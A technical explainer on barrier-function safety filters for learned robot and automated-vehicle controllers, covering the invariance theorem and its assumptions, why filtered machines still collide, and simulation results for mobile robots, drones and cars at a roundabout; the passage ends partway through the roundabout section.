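# Barrier-based safety filters for learned controllers and the collisions that remain

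## How a safety filter chooses an action, and what its guarantee assumes

A safety filter is software that sits between a controller and the machine it drives. At every control step, the controller proposes an action, such as a wheel speed or a set of joint torques. The filter passes the action on if it is safe and otherwise sends the machine a different one. Engineers put such filters on cars, drones, robot arms and walking robots. Filters are especially useful when the controller is a neural network trained from experience, because there is no proof of how it will act in situations missing from its training.

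Many filters rely on a barrier function, a number computed from the machine's state that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. A theorem guarantees that a machine using such a filter never crosses that boundary, but only under conditions that a given robot may or may not meet. Measured results vary, though the two here are consistent with the theorem. In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Kim (2026) simulated a robot among 20 moving obstacles, and a barrier filter cut the share of runs with a collision from 19.4% to 10.8%. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) tested another barrier filter in simulation on 115 km of recorded roundabout traffic and counted no collisions.

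### The loop and the three ways to intervene

Each control step begins with an estimate of the state, meaning the machine's position and speed and the positions of obstacles. The original controller, or policy, uses this estimate to compute the *nominal action*, which is the action before filtering. The filter tests the nominal action against a model of how the machine moves and sends the resulting action to the motors. The machine moves, the sensors take new readings, and the next step begins.

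The filter needs no information about the task. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) treat this as the design's main appeal, because an engineer can build the filter once, use it with any policy, and retrain the policy without changing the filter.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 works that combine a learned policy with hard safety guarantees and sorts them by how they change the action. Masking lets the policy choose only from actions already verified as safe. Replacement swaps a rejected action for a fallback, which may be an emergency manoeuvre or a random draw from the verified actions. Projection changes a rejected action to the closest safe one. Suppose a car's policy favours a hard left turn that would hit the kerb. Masking would remove that turn from the policy's options. A replacement filter might brake, while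 a projection filter would turn the wheels as far left as is safe.

Barrier filters usually project, meaning they replace each rejected action with the nearest acceptable one. This keeps corrections small, but it puts every replacement on the boundary of the acceptable actions. A policy that keeps proposing unsafe actions therefore keeps the machine operating at the limit, where a small error in the model or the sensors is enough to cause a collision.

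A filter can also run during training, often with a *correction penalty*, which penalises the policy in proportion to how much the filter changed its action. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, penalising the policy for proposing unsafe actions produced the highest rewards and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection.

### Where the idea came from

Computer scientists reached the idea through software verification. Roderick Bloem and co-workers proposed a *shield*, a component attached to a system to enforce safety rules while it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the shield to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and reward. Its method states the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for what must always or never happen, and computes the shield in advance by solving a game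 between the system and its environment. The solution has to account for later steps, since a car heading for a cliff must slow down long before the edge. "Shield" is now a common synonym for safety filter.

Reachability filters grew out of the study of pursuit games, in which one player chases another. Rufus Isaacs analysed these games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. Control engineers later treated safety as such a game, in which the controller avoids failure and the worst possible disturbance drives the system toward it. Solving the game gives the largest possible safe set, but Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of the exact computation at about six state variables.

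Barrier functions come from control theory. In the 1940s Nagumo found the condition under which a moving system never leaves a given set. In the 2000s researchers verifying systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching arrived at nearly the same condition and called it a barrier certificate. Wieland and Allgöwer extended it to systems with a control input in 2007. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), Ames, Xu and colleagues loosened the condition and built it into a small optimisation problem that a computer solves at every control step. Their examples were adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) described barrier functions on the VISTA F-16, a jet aircraft.

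### The barrier condition

Write x for the state and u for the action. The standard model of the machine is

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f(x) is the motion that occurs whatever the action, called the drift, and g(x)u is the part the action contributes. A barrier function h assigns a number to every state, and the *safe set* consists of the states where h(x) ≥ 0. For a robot near a wall, h could be the distance to the wall in metres.

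A proper safe set excludes states from which a collision is unavoidable, even if none has happened yet. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

The function h is a *control barrier function*, or CBF, if at every safe state some available action satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate of change of h, which equals ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Most implementations multiply h by a positive constant, also written α. The inequality limits how fast h can fall. h can fall quickly far from danger, where it is large, but cannot fall at all at the edge of the safe set, where the right-hand side is zero. With a constant α, h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so a machine that starts inside the safe set can approach the edge but never reach it. Older conditions required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, which would prevent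 a robot from moving toward a wall even when the wall is far away.

The actions that respect the actuator limits and satisfy the inequality at the current state form the *admissible set*. To pick one of them, the filter takes the nominal action u₀ and solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over all u within the actuator limits, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, the problem is a quadratic program (QP), hence the name *CBF-QP*. Such programs are quick to solve. Ames and colleagues mention walking robots and scale-model cars that ran controllers of this type 200 to 1,000 times a second. *Characterizing Smooth Safety Filters via the Implicit Function Theorem* (2023) gives a formula for the solution when there is one constraint and no actuator limits. Let a be the amount by which the nominal action satisfies the condition (negative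 if it fails) and b the squared length of ∇h(x)·g(x). The filter adds max(0, −a/b) times the vector ∇h(x)·g(x) to the nominal action. This leaves the action unchanged if it already satisfies the condition and otherwise pushes it away from danger until the condition just holds.

Suppose a robot is a *single integrator*, a model in which the action sets the velocity directly. It stands 0.5 m from a wall, α is 1 per second, and the nominal action is to drive at the wall at 2 m/s. Driving toward the wall at speed v makes h fall at v metres per second, so the condition becomes −v ≥ −1 × 0.5, or v ≤ 0.5 m/s. The nominal speed exceeds this limit, so the filter sends the closest admissible speed, 0.5 m/s. (In the formula, a = −1.5 and b = 1, so the correction is 1.5 m/s away from the wall.) When the robot is 0.4 m away, the limit is 0.4 m/s. The robot is 18 cm from the wall after one second and 7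 cm after two, and it never touches the wall. If the nominal speed were 0.3 m/s, the filter would not change it at first.

Digital controllers work in steps, and the discrete form of the condition compares h at one step with h at the next:

h(next) ≥ (1 − η) h(now), with 0 < η ≤ 1

The number η is the largest fraction of h that the machine may use up in one step. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states the matching guarantee that h stays at or above zero if it starts there and the condition holds at every step. This follows by induction, since 1 − η is never negative. With η = 1, the filter only checks that the next state is safe. With a smaller η, the filter steps in earlier and more gently. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats η as a tuning parameter. In the wall example, control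 steps of 0.1 s correspond to η = 0.1, and the robot may cover up to 5 cm in its first step.

### The invariance theorem

*Forward invariance* is the property that a system starting in a set stays in it for all future time. The theorem in the form of Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, has these hypotheses:

- h is continuously differentiable, and its gradient does not vanish anywhere on the boundary of the safe set.
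- h is a CBF on a region that contains the safe set.
- The controller always picks an action from the admissible set.
- The controller is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the state produces at most a proportionally small change in the action. This ensures that the equations of motion have exactly one solution.

Under these hypotheses the safe set is forward invariant, meaning that a state that starts in the set stays in it. The state can leave only through the boundary, where h = 0. Because α(h) is also 0 there, the barrier condition reduces to dh/dt ≥ 0, so h is not decreasing at any boundary point. By Nagumo's theorem, when the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, the state stays in the set if and only if this holds.

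The theorem also covers states just outside the safe set. Where h is negative, −α(h) is positive, so the condition forces h to rise. Ames and colleagues stress that this is useful in practice, because noise and modelling errors may push a real machine out of its safe set, and the same controller then steers it back. This helps when the violation is shallow, but the correction comes too late if h = 0 already means contact with a wall.

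The second hypothesis is the hard part. Kim objects that many robotics papers take h from geometry, for instance the squared distance to an obstacle minus a squared radius, put it in a CBF-QP and then cite the theorem. Such a function is only a *candidate barrier*. To show that it is a *valid barrier*, someone must prove that the admissible set is never empty on the safe set under the machine's true actuator limits. Without that proof, the argument is circular because it assumes that the robot can always stay safe and then concludes that it does.

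The objection is fair, but it does not apply to filters whose designers computed a set of states that a controller can provably keep the system inside. Krasowski and colleagues did this for a pendulum and for a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, drawing the disturbances from a known bounded range. None of the filtered policies left the set during training, while the unfiltered ones kept leaving it even after their learning had levelled off. The proof was possible largely because these are small systems with well-understood physics.

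### How a filtered machine can still collide

The guarantee can fail when any of its hypotheses is false. Some hypotheses concern the theorem itself, and others concern whether its symbols accurately describe the physical world.

- *A start outside the safe set.* The guarantee covers only motion that begins with h ≥ 0. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van can put a car outside its safe set in an instant. The roundabout guarantee of Xu and colleagues therefore assumes that collisions are avoidable at the start and remain so whenever a new vehicle appears.
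- *An empty admissible set.* A machine with inertia may be moving too fast for its brakes, or two obstacles may close in so that avoiding one means hitting the other. No action then satisfies all the constraints, and the program is *infeasible*. A programmer can add *slack*, a penalised allowance that lets the program return an action although a barrier condition is violated, or can command an emergency stop. The theorem covers neither. Kim names competing constraints as one possible reason for the collisions that remained in the crowd.
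- *A wrong model.* The filter computes dh/dt from f and g. If the floor is slippery or the load heavier than expected, h falls faster than computed. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, analysed how the guarantee holds up when f is perturbed. A common remedy is a *margin*, an amount by which the designer tightens the barrier condition to absorb error.
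- *A wrong barrier.* The value of h may be positive in a state where the machine is already touching something, for example because h measures distance from the robot's body and ignores its outstretched arm. A neural network that has learned h from data can be wrong in less obvious places. Hsu and colleagues warn that filters built on learned safety estimates carry no guarantee of their own.
- *Wrong sensing.* The filter evaluates h at the estimated state. Suppose the sensor in the wall example overstates the distance by 0.2 m. The robot then hits the wall after about 1.25 seconds, at 0.2 m/s, while the filter still computes a clearance of 20 cm.
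- *Motion between control steps.* The continuous condition has to hold at all times, but a computer enforces it only when it runs. Raise α to 5 per second in the wall example and the speed limit at 0.5 m becomes 2.5 m/s, so the nominal 2 m/s passes. If the next control step comes 0.3 s later, the robot has by then travelled 0.6 m, which is through the wall. Hsu and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that α times the step length be less than one. The discrete condition avoids the problem at the control steps themselves but is silent about the time between them.
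- *A hazard with no constraint.* A filter that keeps a robot off the walls does nothing about a staircase. There is a subtler version too. According to *When are safety filters safe?* (2025), a filter can enforce its constraint perfectly while other parts of the state, which h does not measure, grow without bound.

Some of these sources are easier to detect than others. The solver flags an infeasible program, and software can log a negative h at the start. The others may leave no warning, since the filter can find an admissible action at every step until the machine hits something. A low count of infeasible steps is therefore weak evidence of safety.

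### Counting failures

The main figure is the *residual collision rate*, the collision rate with the filter running. It means little without the unfiltered rate, since a residual rate of 10% is a large improvement if the policy alone collides in half of runs but a small one if it collides in 11%. The unit also has to be stated, because researchers use several.

Robot-learning experiments mostly count failures per episode, where an episode is one attempt at the task. Kim ran 500 episodes for each setting and counted those with a collision. Traffic studies may count failures per kilometre. Other studies count the time steps at which the robot touches something or h is negative. If a robot leans against a wall for 50 time steps in one episode, that is one failure when counting by episode and 50 when counting by time step.

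Papers often omit the information needed to convert one unit of failure rate into another. A failure probability of 0.1% per step adds up to 18% over an episode of 200 steps if the steps fail independently, and to less if failures cluster. The roundabout recordings in Xu and colleagues cover 1,264 vehicles and 115 km, or about 90 m per vehicle. If one vehicle had collided, the rate would have been 0.9 per 100 km, or 0.08% of vehicles. Neither figure is comparable with Kim's 10.8% of episodes, because exposure length, traffic density and the behaviour of other agents all differ. The ratio of filtered to unfiltered failures within one experiment is roughly comparable across experiments.

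A result of zero collisions also needs careful interpretation, because seeing none in 100 independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate as high as about 3%. Such a result cannot prove that a barrier works as claimed, although a collision can disprove the claim.

Even an accurate collision rate can flatter a filter, because a robot that never moves rarely hits anything. Researchers call the milder form of this the "freezing robot" problem: the robot is so cautious that it stops making progress. Two further measurements guard against it. The *intervention rate* is the share of steps on which the filter changes the nominal action. A high rate means that the filter is doing much of the driving and that the policy's own skill counts for little. In the quadrotor experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, lower intervention rates often went with higher rewards. (Masking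 leaves no rejected action to count, so there they measured how far the set of permitted actions had shrunk.)

Task success is the other measurement, and it can fall even when the filter works as designed. If a robot's goal lies directly behind a round pillar, the nominal action points straight at the pillar, the filter removes the forward motion, and no sideways motion remains to carry the robot around it. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) covers standstills like this, which the system settles into by itself, and *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also covers endless loops. All of these cases would count as successes for the filter in a table of collision rates.

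Kim's crowd experiment passes this test. With the filter on, the robot reached its goal in 89.2% of episodes, up from 80.6% without it. In both conditions the success and collision rates add up to 100%, which suggests that the filter reduced collisions without leaving the robot stranded in the crowd.

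## Simulated robots with and without inertia

Kim ran the crowd experiment to support a broader criticism, that promises of safety in many robotics papers rest on assumptions that should be proved. Simpler simulations in the same review show the possible consequences. Barrier filters prevented all collisions for two kinds of simulated robot. For a third kind, which differed in having inertia, the collision rate ranged from zero to 82% depending on how Kim tuned the filter.

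### Guarantees that assume their conclusion

Kim reduces the faulty argument to assuming that some controller keeps the robot in its safe set for all time, then stating as a theorem that the robot stays in its safe set for all time under this controller. The circularity is obvious in this form, but citing the invariance theorem for a function that is only a candidate barrier amounts to the same argument. In Kim's example, the assumption would make a robot safe even if it were touching a wall and moving into it at the speed of light, with an acceleration limit of 1 m/s².

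Whether a designer can show that a candidate is valid depends on how the machine moves, what its actuators can do, the choice of h and α, and the range of states for which the designer claims safety. The first two are physical facts, while the designer can adjust the other three. If the designer ignores the motors' limits, the inequality is easy to satisfy on paper, but the filter commands actions the motors cannot produce. For systems with few state variables, engineers can compute the largest safe set or approximate it from inside. Xu and colleagues answer the complaint by constructing a valid barrier for cars in their roundabout filter.

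Kim is equally critical of some common substitutes for a proof. Many learning methods penalise a policy during training for breaking a barrier condition. Kim calls the result "safety-informed" at best, because the policy can still trade safety for reward. A hard constraint in an optimisation program guarantees safety only if the program stays solvable at every future step.

The argument so far is purely logical. To estimate how often a filter with an unproven barrier will let a robot crash, an engineer has to look at how the proof fails on a particular machine.

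### A robot that needs room to stop

The simplest system on which a barrier based only on distance fails is a *double integrator*, a model in which the action sets acceleration. Suppose one moves along a line toward a wall, where p is its distance from the wall, v is its velocity (negative when it approaches) and u is its acceleration, which can be at most u_max in either direction. The obvious candidate barrier is h = p. Its rate of change, dh/dt = v, does not depend on u, so no action can change whether the barrier condition v ≥ −αp holds at the current instant. The filter passes every action if the condition holds and has no solution if it doesn't.

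The *relative degree* of h is the number of times it must be differentiated before the action appears, which here is two. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2026) warn of a subtler version of the same problem in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions*. Designers usually assume the relative degree is the same at every state. Where it is not, the filter can go inactive and let large, possibly unsafe actions through.

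The set p ≥ 0 has a second defect, which is that it contains states no controller can rescue. A robot that approaches at speed s and brakes as hard as it can needs s/u_max seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is s/2, so it covers s²/(2u_max). It can avoid the wall only if

p ≥ v²/(2u_max) whenever v < 0

With the 5 m/s² acceleration limit in Kim's simulations, the robot needs 10 cm to stop from 1 m/s and 2.5 m to stop from 5 m/s. The safe set should exclude any state in which the robot has less room than it needs to stop.

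The usual repair is a *high-order barrier*, which applies the barrier condition twice. The designer defines a second function, ψ = dh/dt + α₁h, and imposes a barrier condition on that:

dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ

If ψ starts at or above zero, it stays there. That means dh/dt ≥ −α₁h at all times, which is the ordinary barrier condition, so h stays at or above zero as well. For the wall, ψ = v + α₁p and dψ/dt = u + α₁v. The action has now appeared, and the filter can enforce

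u ≥ −(α₁ + α₂)v − α₁α₂p

The drawback is a smaller safe set, since the robot must satisfy ψ ≥ 0 as well as p ≥ 0. Its approach speed may therefore be at most α₁p.

It remains to check that the brakes can always deliver the required u. Set both gains to α. At approach speed s the condition becomes u ≥ 2αs − α²p, which is most demanding when p is as small as the safe set allows. That happens on the boundary ψ = 0, where p = s/α, and the requirement there is

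u ≥ 2αs − αs = αs

The robot must be able to brake at α times its speed. With a braking limit of 5 m/s², the barrier is valid for head-on approaches to a wall at up to 5 m/s if α is 1, but only up to 1 m/s if α is 5. A high α lets the robot approach the wall quickly and then requires more braking than it can produce.

The second gain has no effect on this result, because the term containing α₂ vanishes when ψ is zero. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove a general form of this for linear systems with linear constraints. Raising the last gain never removes an admissible action from a safe state, whereas the earlier gains determine which states count as safe. Their example is a double integrator with an acceleration limit of 2 and five constraints. At one state inside the supposedly safe set,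 the filter needed an acceleration of 2.6. They halved the first gain of two constraints, which removed that state from the set, and then used a linear program to prove that every remaining state has an admissible action. Kim asks for this kind of proof, though the system here has only two state variables.

### What happened in the simulations

Kim compared a CBF-QP with a naive constraint that only requires the robot to be clear of obstacles a step or two ahead. Kim did no runs without a constraint, so the naive one has to serve as the baseline. The simulated mobile robots were discs of 0.25 m radius, and the controller ran every 0.01 s. Kim placed ten round obstacles of 0.4 m radius at random in a 10 m square and sent a robot from a random start to a random goal, 100 times per setting.

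Two of the robots were *driftless*, meaning that they stand still when the action is zero. One was a single integrator with a top speed of 5 m/s, and the other was a flat three-link arm that takes joint velocities as commands. Neither collided in any trial, whether it used the naive constraint or the barrier at any gain from 1 to 5. Such a robot can always stop instantly, so the admissible set is never empty among fixed obstacles. Kim calls this *passively safe*. A paper that states its theorem for machines in general but demonstrates it on a single integrator has therefore shown little about its barrier. The arm's lack of collisions also depends on a modelling choice, since a real arm has mass and cannot change its joint velocities instantly.

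The third robot was a double integrator with an acceleration limit of 5 m/s². The naive constraint failed in 87% to 93% of its trials, depending on the top speed, because it covers only the next two steps of 0.01 s and the robot needs longer than that to stop. At 1 m/s, the robot travels 2 cm in two steps but needs 10 cm to stop. At 5 m/s, it travels 10 cm but needs 2.5 m. The solver reported no infeasible program in any of these trials, so an engineer monitoring it would have had no warning.

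The CBF-QP did better, but how much better depended heavily on the gain. The table gives the percentage of trials with a collision for each gain and top speed. The number in brackets is αs, the braking in m/s² that the wall calculation requires at that top speed.

| Both gains | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (1) | 0 (2) | 0 (3) | 0 (4) | 0 (5) |
| 2 | 0 (2) | 0 (4) | 0 (6) | 0 (8) | 0 (10) |
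| 3 | 0 (3) | 31 (6) | 33 (9) | 32 (12) | 30 (15) |
| 4 | 17 (4) | 68 (8) | 68 (12) | 63 (16) | 60 (20) |
| 5 | 50 (5) | 80 (10) | 82 (15) | 77 (20) | 74 (25) |

The overall trend fits the derivation, but the results for several combinations of gain and top speed do not. With a gain of 2 and top speeds of 3, 4 and 5 m/s, the wall calculation gives a required acceleration above the available 5 m/s², yet Kim recorded no collisions and no infeasible programs in those 300 trials.

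Part of the explanation is that the simulated barrier was probably not the distance to a wall. A 2025 version of Kim's code library, *safe_control*, uses the squared distance between the centres of robot and obstacle, minus 1.01 times the square of their combined radius. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, writes out the high-order condition for a barrier of this form. For a head-on approach with equal gains, the braking it requires on the boundary works out to

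αs − s²/ρ

where ρ is the distance to the obstacle's centre. The second term appears because, at constant speed, a squared distance falls more and more slowly as the robot gets closer. With Kim's dimensions and a gain of 2, the requirement comes to 3.1 m/s² at 3 m/s, 4.1 at 4 m/s and 5.1 at 5 m/s. Only the last exceeds the limit, and only just.

A robot that starts far away also never reaches the states that require the most braking. If it cruises toward a wall at speed s, the filter begins to brake at a distance of 2s/α from the boundary. Solving the equation of motion from there gives a peak braking of αs/e, or about 0.37αs. For a gain of 2 and a speed of 5 m/s, the peak is 3.7 m/s², which the robot can manage. A robot on the boundary at that speed would need 10 m/s². The simulated robots may not have reached 5 m/s either. In *safe_control*, the top speed is a setting of the nominal controller,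 which slows the robot as it nears the goal. With the default gains, a robot that starts at rest 8 m from its goal peaks at just under 4 m/s even when the top speed is set to 5 m/s. This may also be why the collision rates hardly change from 2 m/s upward.

The lack of collisions at a gain of 2 is therefore weak evidence that the barrier is valid at that gain. The robot probably never entered the states in which a proof would fail. A person stepping out from behind a pillar, or a shove from behind, could immediately put it in one of those states, and 100 trials with fixed obstacles would not have revealed this. More trials of the same kind would not help much, since they would sample the same easy approaches.

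The calculation also errs in the other direction. At 1 m/s, gains of 4 and 5 require decelerations of 4 and 5 m/s² against a wall, and less against a round obstacle. The brakes can supply this, yet 17% and 50% of trials ended in a collision. Infeasibility does not explain these collision rates or most of the others in the table. At a gain of 5 and 2 m/s, 80% of trials had a collision, but only 1% had an infeasible program. The invariance theorem rules out collisions when the program stays feasible and the theorem's other hypotheses hold, so at least one of those hypotheses must have been false in the trials that stayed feasible and still had a collision.

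Kim's table does not separate the causes, but the code suggests two. First, the CBF-QP in *safe_control* constrains only the nearest obstacle, so the robot may already be moving too fast to avoid a second obstacle when that one becomes the nearest and enters the program. Second, the factor of 1.01 in the barrier leaves only about 3 mm between robot and obstacle, and a higher gain lets the robot close more of the distance to the obstacle sooner. In Rahmadiansah's simulated drone flights, raising both gains from 1.6 to 2.4 cut the smallest clearance from 2.3 mm to 0.2 mm. With so little clearance, a small error from the 0.01 s time step could register as a collision. Both explanations are conjectures, and separating them would take a rerun with every obstacle in the program and a few centimetres of margin.

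Rahmadiansah's study shows the effect of braking limits alone more clearly, because it kept the gains at 2 and varied the acceleration limit. A simulated quadrotor, treated as a double integrator at fixed altitude, followed a path among three round obstacles, two of them in its way. With limits of 0.75 m/s² and above, the program was always feasible and the drone kept its required clearance. With a limit of 0.5 m/s², the program was infeasible at 352 recorded steps. The software then fell back on the nominal action, clipped to the limit, and the drone went 1.42 m inside the required clearance, as deep as it had gone with no filter. The change between these two limits roughly matches the 0.37αs estimate, since the path called for speeds of up to about 1 m/s. The failed flight also had the smallest tracking error in the series, because the drone never made the detour needed to avoid the obstacles.

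### Moving crowds and contradictory constraints

Standing still keeps a driftless robot safe only if the obstacles don't move. A pedestrian can still close the distance to a stationary robot, which Kim compares to a drift that the robot cannot control. Any safety guarantee then depends on an assumption about how fast the obstacles can move and on whether the robot can outpace them.

In the crowd test, where the filter cut collisions from 19.4% to 10.8% of episodes, Kim also trained the policy with a reward derived from the barrier condition. The reward alone gave 15.6%, and the reward and the filter together gave 9.8%. Out of 500 episodes, that is 97 with a collision under neither, 78 with the reward, 54 with the filter and 49 with both. If the episodes are independent, the filter's effect is too large to be chance. The reward's effect is less certain, since a gap of 19 episodes in 500 could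 plausibly arise by luck, and the gap of five between the last two conditions easily could. (CBF-RL, a related method, runs the filter itself during training.)

About half the collisions remained even with the best combination. Kim suggests that competing constraints are partly to blame, and a simple example shows how they can conflict. Suppose a single integrator is between two obstacles, one approaching from the left and one from the right, each 0.5 m away and moving at 1 m/s. Let u_x be the robot's velocity to the right, h the gap to each obstacle, and α = 1 per second. The gap on the right shrinks at 1 + u_x, and the barrier condition allows it to shrink at no more than αh = 0.5 m/s, so u_x ≤ −0.5. By the same reasoning, the gap on the left requires u_x ≥ 0.5.

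On a plot of the robot's possible velocities, with u_x on the horizontal axis, the first condition allows only the half-plane to the left of −0.5, and the second allows only the half-plane to the right of +0.5. These do not overlap, so the admissible set is empty, and stronger motors would not change that. A fast robot might still escape sideways if the obstacles are narrow, but the barrier conditions don't account for this because sideways motion changes neither gap at this instant.

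If the obstacles are not directly opposite each other, the half-planes overlap in a wedge, and the robot's top speed again determines whether it can satisfy both constraints. If one obstacle approaches from each side at an angle θ from straight ahead, the slowest admissible action is to back straight away at 0.5/cos θ m/s, which is 0.7 m/s at 45° and 2.9 m/s at 80°. A robot with a top speed of 2 m/s therefore has an admissible action at 45° but none at 80°, although it could satisfy either constraint alone.

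A higher gain delays the conflict. With α = 2, the two conditions in the head-on example meet at u_x = 0, so the robot can stand still for the moment. But if the robot has inertia, a higher gain raises the braking requirement, so a gain that works in a crowd may require more braking than the robot can produce.

Engineers have several ways of dealing with an empty admissible set, none of them complete. One is to test for it, which detects the conflict but doesn't resolve it. When all the constraints bound the same component of the action, the exact test of Mousavi and colleagues compares the largest lower bound with the smallest upper bound, including the actuator limits. In the example, the largest lower bound (0.5) exceeds the smallest upper bound (−0.5), so the program has no solution.

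Slack keeps the program solvable but makes it harder to tell why the barrier constraint was violated. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a positive slack shows that the solver violated the constraint under the chosen penalty, but does not by itself show that no admissible action existed. A filter with a low penalty on slack can violate a constraint that it could have met.

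A more ambitious remedy is to act before the set becomes empty. *Polytope Volume Monitoring Problem* (2025) presents a filter that monitors how much room the constraints leave for the action and steers the vehicle to keep some. In three simulated cases with several obstacles and input limits, a vehicle with this filter reached its goal every time, while one with an ordinary filter got stuck at the obstacles in two. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an ordinary filter can let a vehicle get into a conflict it could have avoided a few seconds earlier.

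### Stopping forever without a collision

A filtered robot can also fail without violating any constraint, like the one that stops in front of a pillar. Whether this failure is minor or serious depends on the geometry.

The goal is at the origin, and a round obstacle of radius r, centred at distance c from the goal, lies between the goal and the robot. The robot is a single integrator and starts on the straight line through the goal and the obstacle's centre. The nominal action and the filter's correction both point along that line, so the robot creeps up to the obstacle's surface and stays there.

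According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026), no tuning can remove this resting point for one round obstacle and a linear controller. At best, there is only one, and it is unstable. Such a point holds only a robot that arrives exactly on the line. The slightest sideways disturbance, which any real sensor or motor will cause, sends the robot around the obstacle.

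A stable one is a trap, and an ordinary controller can create it. Suppose the controller pulls the robot toward the goal with gain k₁ along the line and gain k₂ across it. When the robot sits on the obstacle's surface slightly to one side of the line, the first pull slides it further around and the second pulls it back. Close to the line, the second is stronger if

k₂/k₁ > 1 + c/r

For an obstacle of 1 m radius centred 3 m from the goal, the threshold is 4. A controller that corrects sideways errors five times as strongly as forward ones exceeds this threshold and will therefore hold the robot behind the obstacle for a whole region of starting positions. In an empty room, the same controller brings the robot to the goal from anywhere.

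Chen and colleagues remove the traps by training. Their method jointly adjusts the controller's gains, the barrier gain α and the weights in the filter's objective, using simulated runs from 512 random starting points at a time, and keeps the controller stable at every stage of training. With one round obstacle, the initial controller had a stable resting point where some runs got stuck. After training, every run reached the goal, and the pattern of paths suggested that a single unstable resting point remained, as the theory predicts. In a harder scene, with five elliptical obstacles inside a rectangular boundary, the initial controller had three stable resting points and one unstable one. After training, all the remaining resting points were unstable, and every sampled run reached the goal.

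These results cover single integrators moving in the plane under linear controllers. A neural network policy could have resting points that are much harder to find.

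## Automated vehicles at a roundabout and an intersection

Driving in traffic combines two difficulties from Kim's simulations. Cars need room to stop, and each must stay clear of several other cars and both edges of its lane at once. The filter of Xu and colleagues still prevented every collision in simulations of a roundabout and an intersection. Five filters that check only the next step reduced collisions by 12% to 82% when tested on the same learned policies.

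### Why checking one step ahead is not enough

A filter is *recursively feasible* if every action it permits leads to a state where it can again find an admissible action. A valid barrier gives a filter this property, but a candidate barrier may not.

The group's previous filter had no such guarantee, although it prevented every collision in its tests. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025) used it to keep a single simulated car between road boundaries of arbitrary shape. They deliberately undertrained a policy, which hit a boundary an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 times per 30-second run on four maps. With the filter on, it hit none in five runs per map. But the car was 16 cm long and could brake at 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity. Brakes that strong can prevent a collision from almost any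 state, so the test was not very demanding. Xu, Che and Alrifaee warn that the program can become infeasible where a road narrows abruptly, especially under tight actuator limits.

The 2026 simulations use tighter limits. The cars are 4.6 m long, brake at no more than 6 m/s² and drive at up to 50 km/h. The policy and the filter set each car's acceleration and steering rate every 0.1 s. In the simulator's model, an acceleration command changes the speed at the next step and the position one step later, so the one-step condition compares the clearance h at those two moments:

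h(two steps ahead) ≥ (1 − λ) h(one step ahead)

This is the discrete barrier condition from the first section, with λ in place of η.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary one at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and λ is 0.5. The car needs about 17 m to stop. It covers 1.4 m per step, so the condition holds without any braking, and the filter does not intervene, until the gap falls below 2.8 m. One step after the gap reaches 2.8 m, it is 1.4 m, and the condition lets it shrink by only 0.7 m in the next step, which would require a speed of 7 m/s. Braking can reduce the car's speed by only 0.6 m/s per step, so no action satisfies the condition, and the car hits the other at more than 45 km/h.

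A smaller λ makes the filter act earlier. With λ = 0.1, braking starts at a gap of 13.9 m, which is still too late. The double-integrator calculation also applies here. The condition can require the car to lose up to λ times its speed per step, so the brakes can always meet it only if λ × 13.9 m/s is at most 0.6 m/s, or λ ≤ 0.043. The car would then have to start slowing 32 m away, at nearly twice its stopping distance. This limit on λ applies only to a straight approach to a stationary obstacle.

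### A barrier that predicts every car stopping

Xu and colleagues build their barrier from a *backup policy*, in which every car brakes as hard as it can until it stops, while steering toward the centre line of its route. At each step the filter predicts what would happen if all the cars followed this policy from then on. The prediction covers 26 steps, or 2.6 s, from 50 km/h and is shorter at lower speeds.

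The filter then finds the smallest clearance along the prediction, separately for each pair of cars and for each side of each car's lane. It subtracts a required minimum of 10 cm between cars and 2 cm from the lane edge to get the *backup value*, B. A car travelling at 50 km/h, 20 m from a stationary car, would stop about 3 m short of it, so B is about 3 m rather than 20 m.

The barrier condition applies to this value:

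B(next) ≥ (1 − λ) B(now)

With λ = 0.5, the filter lets the car in the example hold its speed for one more step, because B would fall from 3.1 m to 1.7 m, which is still more than half its previous value. Holding speed for another step would lower B to about 0.3 m, below the limit of 0.9 m, so the filter makes the car brake at about 2 m/s² with 18.6 m still to go. The one-step filter with the same λ would not have made the car brake until it had 2.8 m to go.

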